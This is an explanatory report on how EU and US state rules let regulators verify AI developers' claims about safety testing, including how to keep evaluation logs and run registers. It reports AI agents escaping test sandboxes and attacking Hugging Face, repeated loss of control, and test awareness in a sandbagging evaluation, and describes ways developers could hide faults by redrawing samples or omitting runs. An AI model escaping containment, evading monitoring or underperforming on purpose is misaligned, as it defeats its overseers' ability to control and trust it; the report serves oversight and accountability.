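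The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

A non-signatory still has to evaluate its models and, under Article 55, show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta could therefore document its tests in some other form, and may not have filed the samples and descriptions that the Code requires. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission tells non-signatories in its guidelines to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

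Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have more time to comply, generally until August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These models include o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three whose biology reports Reed and his co-authors graded.

### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.3 of the Code lists what a signatory must tell the AI Office about its tests. The table compares that list with the four kinds of process claim.

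| Process claim | What the Model Report must contain | What Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | How the developer elicited the model, and what access and resources its testers had | Hours, token budgets or the number of configurations tried |
| Version | How scores compare across versions of the model | A hash or other identifier for the checkpoint behind each score |
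| Attempts | How the developer ran and scored each evaluation | The number of runs |
| Omissions | All results relevant to understanding the systemic risks | A list of the tests and runs left out |

The AI Office could reasonably argue that a description of how a test was run has to include the number of runs. The Code's glossary supports this, because it lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance as ways to show that a result is valid. But a developer that wrote "we ran the test several times" could also argue that it had described how the test was run.

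The developer must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. It must add any other transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Elsewhere in the report, it must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for problems such as under-elicitation.

The developer must describe to the AI Office the access and resources it gave outside evaluators, or arrange for the evaluators to send that information directly. If the evaluators send it, the AI Office gets their own account of how long they had and which version they used.

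Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have the report by the time the developer places the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A developer can file up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report covers the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but not the test documentation. People could therefore be using a new model for three weeks before the regulator learns how the developer tested it.

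The developer also has to update the report if something materially undermines its case for release, such as further training that changes the model's abilities. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the new version. This helps when a model's weights change but its name doesn't, although the developer is the first to judge whether a change is big enough to require an update.

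Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, though they needn't compile them until the AI Office asks. The measure doesn't expressly require them to keep the evaluation logs. A developer that deleted its logs after a year could still have a complete description on file, but it couldn't supply additional random samples.

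The public gets much less information than the regulator. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories may remove sensitive commercial information.

### How developers must run the tests

Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests themselves. Elicitation must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best. If every leading developer stopped its hacking tests at 10 million tokens, that budget might count as best practice but would still fall short of the Code's standard. AISI's published results at 100 million tokens would give the regulator good reason to ask for a larger one.

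Developers must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The developer chooses who those people are when it writes its risk scenarios, so a company that considers only lone amateurs sets itself an easier minimum than one that also considers a well-funded criminal group. The state-of-the-art requirement limits what a company can gain this way, but the AI Office needs to check which attackers the company considered before it judges the company's elicitation effort.

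The test set-up must also match the model's expected use. If a developer plans to sell the model inside a coding product that condenses earlier steps, it should test the model with an equivalent harness. This would prevent some of the under-elicitation described earlier, where a model did better in a harness that the testers hadn't used.

Evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model, "if it exists". The Code doesn't expressly require developers to make such a version. But they must still minimise under-elicitation, and the Code names fine-tuning as one way to do so. They must also give testers enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a score. A developer that blamed a low score on refusals and did nothing about them would have trouble showing that it had met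 these requirements.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, including designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. SecureBio had at most six working days with GPT-5.5. This may still comply with the Code, because the 20-day figure is only an example and a tester with a finished set of questions can work faster. But a developer that allows a week for a new and complicated test should have to explain why that was enough.

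Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the developer can't find any after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. So a developer can use low scores from its own tests to avoid outside testing. If weak elicitation produced those scores, the exemption would exclude the outside evaluators most likely to notice. The benchmarks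 must follow the Code's evaluation rules, and the developer must justify the exemption in its Model Report, but the AI Office would have to detect the weak elicitation from the developer's own account.

### What five random samples can show

Five transcripts are enough to reveal a fault that affects most of a test. In them, the regulator can see the prompt, which tools the model used and whether it answered in the expected form. The regulator might well have learned from five transcripts why GPT-5.5 scored below chance on protein binding. One would have been enough if the model had named all five candidates every time, or refused every time.

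They are much less useful for finding occasional faults. The pass@k formula gives the chance of catching one, where p is the share of faulty transcripts and k is the number of samples.

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

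Five samples also give only a very rough estimate of how common a fault is. If the model refuses in two of the five, the 95 per cent interval for its refusal rate runs from about 5 to 85 per cent.

The minimum is five random transcripts, whether the evaluation is a short quiz or a large set of simulated attacks. In OpenAI's cyber ranges for GPT-5.5, the failed certificate scenario accounted for 16 of the 240 trials, so five random transcripts from the whole set would have a 29 per cent chance of including at least one of those 16. The AI Office could ask for more transcripts, and OpenAI might have to include some of the failed attempts anyway if they materially affect the understanding of the risk.

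Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find the six with accidental internet access. If those runs came from 100 evaluations of equal size, the AI Office would have received 500 samples, five from each, with about a 2 per cent chance of including an affected run. It would have needed about 55,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance. Searching every transcript, as Anthropic did, is a much better way to look for a rare fault.

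The samples may also leave out the model's reasoning. This measure of the Code requires "inputs and outputs", such as completions and trajectories, but doesn't mention written reasoning. Five transcripts from Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 would have had a 97 per cent chance of showing signs of test awareness if they included that reasoning, but with only the final answers they might have shown nothing unusual.

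The developer draws the samples itself, and the Code doesn't specify a method or require anyone to watch. If a fifth of the transcripts contain an embarrassing fault, about one in three random draws of five transcripts will contain none. A dishonest developer could keep drawing until it got a clean set, which would take about three tries on average, and every transcript it filed would be genuine. It could also remove some runs before making the draw.

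The AI Office could prevent the repeated draws by asking for a numbered list of all the runs and then choosing the numbers itself. The Code doesn't require this procedure, but nothing in it stops the AI Office from asking. A complete list would also show how many runs there were.

### Which results are relevant

A developer that ran a danger test ten times and reported only the most reassuring run would break the rule that it must report "all results" relevant to systemic risk. The other nine runs are relevant because they show how much the result depends on luck. The developer would also break the rule if it left out a finished test because the score was too high.

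Other cases leave more room for argument. A developer might say that a high score from an early checkpoint has little to do with the released model, or that a successful run was faulty. It might call the prompts it tried while building a test engineering work rather than evaluation. The Code also allows lighter tests during development that don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, and a developer could claim that the results of these tests are too rough to report.

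The AI Office has good answers to most of these arguments. The Code requires comparisons across model versions and test settings, so results from an early checkpoint or a different prompt can be relevant even if the developer prefers another result. Signatories also agree to interpret the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a developer has a weak case if it must read "relevant" narrowly to leave out a worrying score.

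The AI Office's larger difficulty is finding out that the result exists. The developer decides what is relevant before the AI Office sees anything, and it doesn't have to list what it excluded or register its tests in advance. A decision to drop a test might be one of the key decisions the developer must keep track of, but the AI Office would have to know to ask about it. An employee could alert the AI Office, which has launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

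### Powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Its power to request information under Article 91 is the most useful one for checking process claims. The Commission can demand the documentation that a provider drew up under Article 55 and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which could include logs, run counts and checkpoint records. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. A provider can reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say.

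Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Office to request access to the model, including the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's employees can use. The Office can also make the provider switch off logging of its tests, so that the provider can't see what the Office tries. It may appoint independent experts after considering any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the past 12 months.

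Even this access wouldn't show how the developer ran its own past tests. For that, the AI Office would still need Article 91.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million figure is the higher one only for companies with turnover below 500 million euros. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent or 7.5 million euros, for bad answers and refused access, but the official text sets the same maximum for those as for other breaches of the Act.

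The rule on misleading information appears in the same clause as Article 91 requests, so it most clearly covers answers to those requests. A false statement in a Model Report might instead be evidence that the developer broke Article 55. The Commission can avoid this uncertainty by formally requesting the same information, since a developer that repeated the false statement in its answer could clearly be fined.

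The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. This matters for honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's mistaken belief that its cyber tests had no internet connection. If a company made the same mistake in a formal answer, the Commission would have to show that the company had been negligent, perhaps by not checking its own network logs.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period. Developers must keep their documentation for ten years, so a developer's description of its tests should still exist even in a slow case. Providers get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

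### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients and describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency.

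The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

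By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The reported questions concern what went wrong in testing but do not cover how hard a developer tried to elicit a dangerous ability or how many runs it left out, though the additional Article 55 questions may have covered this.

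No Article 92 evaluation or fine appears to be public yet. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office says it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. These dialogues may get answers quickly from a cooperative company, but they are private, so outsiders learn little from them.

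Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have written an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results.

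The AI Office has few people to do that checking. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Christoph. Working full time, all 36 staff would need about four months to spend ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July.

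## What California and other US states require

California's officials routinely learn much less about a developer's tests than the EU's AI Office does. The state's main law on advanced AI is SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It relies on developers' own summaries and sets penalties for false statements. When Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General, wanted details of what had gone wrong in OpenAI's tests, he had to subpoena the company. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI under laws that predate SB 53.

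### What developers have to publish

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its framework. The law lets the developer put all of this in a system card (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025).

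A bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gives a narrow definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Tests of hacking and bioweapons knowledge clearly concern such risks, but a test of whether a model gives sound medical advice doesn't.

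The law doesn't require a developer to keep evaluation logs or to disclose how it elicited the model's abilities, how many attempts it made, which checkpoint it tested or which results it left out. A developer might comply by writing, "We tested the model for help with biological weapons and found no significant capability. One outside organisation took part." OpenAI could probably leave all nine open questions about GPT-5.5 unanswered without breaking this part of the law.

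These public summaries are due only when a developer makes a model available to someone else. For models that it uses internally, a large developer must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from California's public records law. Its officials get only the summaries, without the sample transcripts that the EU's AI Office receives.

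Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to the committee, lawmakers responded to opposition by dropping the independent audits planned to start in 2030 and by no longer making internal risk assessments public. The audits would have been more useful than the public assessments for checking process claims, because an auditor could have compared a developer's summary with its records.

### Why the summer's incidents fell outside the law

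Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

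*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face fell outside these rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the gap was a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

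In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover a model that escaped its test environment but stayed within the developer's own network, although such an escape would also show that the developer had been wrong about its test conditions. The proposal would add no requirements on elicitation, sample counts or omitted results.

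### False statements, redactions and whistleblowers

The rule most relevant to process claims bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their own frameworks. A developer that chooses to disclose its sample count therefore has to report it accurately.

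The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic honestly believed that its cyber tests were offline, but if it had said so in a system card without checking, the state could still have called the statement unreasonable.

Under SB 53, courts can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that lawmakers cut from $10 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its revenue. For OpenAI or Google, legal fees and damage to their reputations would probably matter more than the penalty.

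Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, if a developer redacts a paragraph of prompts from its biology chapter, an investigator could ask to see it four years later. These requirements don't apply to details that were never in the document, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave them out of its first draft.

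An employee may be the only person who can tell the state about a missing test. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

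Someone who runs bioweapons tests probably qualifies for this protection, but an engineer who only maintains the log server might not. That engineer could use an older California law that protects employees who report legal violations in general. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections, but developers hire outside firms to build and run some of their tests. If a contractor's employee had noticed in May that Anthropic's "offline" tests were online and reported it, SB 53 wouldn't have protected them.

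### When would "we used state-of-the-art elicitation" break the law?

Suppose a large developer tests whether its model can carry out simulated network attacks. Under its framework, a success rate of 30 per cent is dangerous. The model succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts with one prompt and a limit of 10 million tokens, and the developer releases it. The developer writes in the system card, "We used state-of-the-art elicitation, and the model remained below our threshold."

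The Attorney General would bring a civil case, so the state would have to show that its account was more likely true than not. It would need evidence on four points.

| Point at issue | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| The statement was about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The system card, the framework and the threat that the test was meant to measure |
| It was false or misleading | Logs of prompts, tools and token limits, and expert testimony about the methods available at the time |
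| The error was material | A rerun of the same checkpoint with better elicitation, and internal papers showing that the release depended on the score |
| The developer lacked good faith, or the statement was unreasonable | Drafts, messages, warnings from testers and refused requests for more time or computing |

The second point is hard to prove. SB 53 doesn't use the phrase "state of the art", though the EU's Code of Practice defines it. The developer could argue that its prompt was excellent, or that "state of the art" expressed an opinion. The state could answer with AISI's results on larger token budgets and evidence of what competitors were doing. That would cast doubt on the claim, but it probably wouldn't be enough if experts disagreed about which methods were standard.

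A rerun would be most useful for deciding whether the false description was material. If the same checkpoint succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts with a better harness and the larger budget, the weak testing would have hidden a result above the threshold. If it succeeded in 14 per cent, the developer could argue that the false description had made no difference. The state would need the original checkpoint and would have to use methods that existed at the time.

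The outcome might then depend on what the testers thought and said. If a tester had emailed, "The curve is still rising at 10 million, we need another week," and a manager had refused and approved the sentence anyway, the good-faith exception would be hard to use. If the testers sincerely thought that 10 million tokens was enough and had checked the recent literature, the exception would probably protect the company even if they were wrong. The result is less clear if whoever wrote the sentence never asked the testers, because that person may have been honest but a court could decide that the claim was unreasonable.

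A precise claim such as "We made 30 attempts at each challenge" would be much easier to test in court than a vague one. If the log contains only ten attempts, the statement is false, and the parties can only dispute whether the error mattered and how it happened. Because SB 53 penalises false statements but doesn't require precise ones, a company's lawyers may prefer vague wording. A rule requiring run counts and checkpoint identifiers would remove the advantage of being vague.

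### Which framework was in force

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The non-profit, which monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping its own safety commitments. OpenAI denied this, telling Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The accusation does not seem to have led to a court case.

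Anyone judging such a dispute needs the framework that applied on the day of release. SB 53 makes that framework harder to identify than it should be, because it gives developers 30 days to publish a material change. A developer could weaken a testing commitment on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. A reader who checked the website on release day would have compared the model's tests with the old framework, which no longer applied.

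The developer must publish a justification with the new version, but it doesn't have to list each change. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions for which the company had published an account. This doesn't prove that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write announcements may be more interested in what is new.

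Some of the changes directly affect testing. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of AI research, measured against 2020 to 2024. It later dropped both the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A model that doubled the pace of research would have met the old example, but the company could dispute whether it met the new wording. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. It later made this discretionary and did not include the change in its 12-item list of changes.

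Saving a document's web address doesn't preserve its wording. Developers replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label, and two of those replacements contained material changes. Anthropic also withdrew three earlier texts of a separate compliance framework. Readers can see the company's list of changes but can't check it against the originals.

The most reliable account of a revision is a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu traced one small Anthropic revision and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries left two unclear. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, where its account left 58 of 86 material changes unclear.

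SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, but this hasn't visibly made the changes clearer. Companies left 60 per cent of material changes unclear in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made changes less clear, and some of the companies may have had other reasons to rewrite their frameworks in 2026. For now, a reader who wants to hold a developer to a testing commitment should download the framework on the day of release, note the date and record the file's hash.

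### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI and the foundation linked to it.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the state could still argue that OpenAI also broke that law, because a breach of another law can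 be used to show that a business practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

Several of the statements that Bonta calls misleading are process claims. According to him, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to keep them from causing harm outside. He alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims it believes but has not yet proved. No court has ruled on them.

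| Subject | The state's allegation | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI misled people about how secure its test environments were | Its models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, and it is now building more isolated environments |
| Monitoring | OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped | It became aware of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, according to the complaint |
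| Number of incidents | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but disclosed only 27 cases publicly | It gave investigators the higher figure itself, according to the state |
| Cooperation | OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages | It has engaged "constructively" and published technical and independent reports |

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also objected that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers did disclose similar incidents, but that has little bearing on whether OpenAI described its own test conditions accurately.

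Of the allegations, the gap between 80 and 27 comes closest to selective reporting. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI left at least two-thirds of the cases out of its public account. But they may count different things, since a company could publish only attacks on outsiders and tell investigators about every escape from a test environment. Even if the figures are comparable, SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report cases in which nobody was hurt. To show deception, the state would have to explain how OpenAI's public statements misled people about the total.

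California's Unfair Competition Law may suit developers' claims about their own safety evaluations better than SB 53 does. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. An honest but false statement about test conditions could therefore violate the older law even if SB 53's good-faith exception protected it.

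Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000. If it counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a violation, the total could be many times larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring the company to change its practices. Such orders could do more than the penalties to make future test records available, if they required the company to keep or share them.

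Four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law in a separate private lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They argue more broadly that the developers can't control the systems they build and have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. A court could accept either this argument or the state's claim that OpenAI misdescribed its tests while rejecting the other.

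### Audits in Illinois and test records in New York

Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, requires the independent audit that California dropped. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The audit covers the section that also requires developers to publish a safety framework. Illinois seems to have borrowed from California's text, since the two states' clauses on using third parties to assess catastrophic risk have the same wording and number, (a)(5).

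How the auditor interprets "compliance" would determine whether such an audit examines evaluation records. The auditor can check that a framework exists and covers the required subjects using only the developer's website, but needs the records to check that the developer did what it promised in the framework. For example, if a company promised to run its final bioweapons tests on the release candidate, only a log that identifies the checkpoint would show whether it had.

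Vague promises would give an auditor little to check. In their frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit only to outside testing that is "appropriate", and OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible". A company could use no outside evaluators for a particular model and still pass an audit against that wording. The auditor could ask why, but would have no fixed standard for judging the answer. An annual audit may also come many months after a test, when the developer may have deleted the logs.

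The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. California's SB 53 has no equivalent rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amended Act, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

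## Keeping evaluation logs and an audit trail

Few laws now in force specify which test records a developer must keep, so a team that wants others to be able to check its process claims has to decide for itself. It has to decide before testing starts, because nobody can reconstruct a discarded prompt or an overwritten checkpoint later. The team needs a log of each run and an audit trail that connects every run to the plan and the published score.

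### What one log must hold

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) open-source software for running evaluations, writes a log for every test, and these logs are a good example to follow. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields. The table applies them to an invented case in which a developer gives its model Larch 3 ten attempts at each of 40 simulated network attacks.

| What to record | Invented entry | Field in Inspect |
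|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | larch-3-step-48000, with the hash of its weights | `model` for the name, `metadata` for the hash |
| Test code and harness | Commit 4e1a7b2, no unsaved changes, and the version of each software package | `revision`, `packages` |
| Prompts and tools | Full instructions, a command line and a Python interpreter | `plan`, `messages`, `events` |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort | `model_generate_config` |
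| Token budget | 50 million per attempt | `token_limit` |
| Inputs and outputs | Every message, tool call and tool result | `messages`, `events` |
| Attempts | 400 planned, 400 completed | `total_samples`, `completed_samples` |
| Errors | Nine attempts restarted after a server fault | `error_retries` |
| Refusals | Two, both scored as failures | `output` for the text; the team adds the count to `metadata` |
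| Scorer | Exact match with the hidden text, version 1.2 | `scorers` |
| Purpose | Final test, run 31-3 | `tags` |
| Person and time | J. Okafor, 14 October 2026, 09:12 UTC | `metadata` for the person, `created` for the time |

Inspect stores the model only as a text name and has no dedicated field for the person who launched the run, so the team has to add the model's hash and that person's identity to the log.

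Inspect records whether the working copy of the code differed from the commit, which is the saved version that the log points to. This entry is easy to overlook. If a tester edits a prompt and runs the test without saving a new commit, the log will point to code that doesn't contain the edit, and the entry will show that the two differed.

If another company runs the model on its servers, the log should name that company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its July 2026 guidance that a model's abilities can differ between providers, because they may serve it with different context lengths or with weights stored at lower precision. Inspect can also record that another model took over during an attempt. This matters for a model like Claude Fable 5, which passes some requests to Opus 4.8.

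Teams often keep the model's answers but not a record of how they graded them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the log should include what the grader received, the marking scheme and the decision. They cite a scoring bug in one of METR's test suites that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 per cent. In some other tests, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A developer that relies on a low score needs to be able to rule out both problems, which it can't do from the score alone.

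Refusals need to be recorded with similar care. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a hacking test with unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that the model had called key steps "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed some clear refusals because models phrase them in many ways. A team should therefore keep the full transcripts as well as the number of refusals, and record how it counted them.

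According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail. It logs warnings about refusals only if the tester turns that option on. A team that expects an audit should change both settings.

People also change logs after a run, often for good reasons. When someone corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score and can record who made the change and why. Someone who marks an attempt as invalid has to give a name, but restoring it doesn't require one. Anyone with permission to overwrite the file can bypass these functions, and preventing that takes cryptographic methods.

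### Listing every run

Even a perfect log covers only one run. Suppose the developer of Larch 3 planned three final runs and would treat an average success rate of 15 per cent or more as dangerous. Its register of runs might look like this:

| Run | Purpose | Status | Successes | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31-1 | Debugging | Finished | Not scored | Five practice tasks |
| 31-2 | Final test | Aborted | 19 of 112 | Server failed; team started again as 31-3 |
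| 31-3 | Final test | Finished | 54 of 400 (13.5%) | |
| 31-4 | Final test | Finished | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | |
| 31-5 | Final test | Never started | None | Cancelled on 20 October to free computing |

If the developer published only run 31-3, with its complete log, every detail would be true and the score would be below the threshold. The two finished runs together have 124 successes in 800 attempts, or 15.5 per cent, which is above the threshold. Including the aborted run raises the rate to 15.7 per cent, though the crash makes this figure rougher. Readers would need the register to know that there were 912 attempts rather than 400.

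Inspect writes a log even when a run fails or someone interrupts it. If the tester resumes the run with Inspect's retry command, Inspect creates a new log file with the same task identifier, so an auditor can link the two. It also tries to reuse the finished attempts. In the invented case, the team started again from the beginning, which removed 19 successes from the score, so the register has to show whether the team resumed the run or restarted it.

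A folder of logs is a poor substitute for a register of every run. Inspect's identifiers are strings such as "Gprr29Mv" rather than consecutive numbers, so a deleted file leaves no gap. Analysts also routinely remove incomplete runs, as Dubois and colleagues did when they prepared their hacking logs. This makes sense for studying how a model behaves, but the remaining files no longer show how many runs crashed.

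Inspect may mark a whole log as "success" even if some attempts never finished, because an operator can close those attempts as terminated after a crash. An auditor should compare the number of planned attempts with the number completed instead of relying on the status.

Ideally, the system that allocates computing issues the run numbers, so that nobody can start a test without creating an entry. A team that tests through an API can also compare its logs with the server's records. For several large providers, Inspect saves the identifier attached to each request, except when it sends requests in batches. If the team's logs contain 9,000 requests and the server's records show 12,000 from the same test account, the team has to explain the other 3,000.

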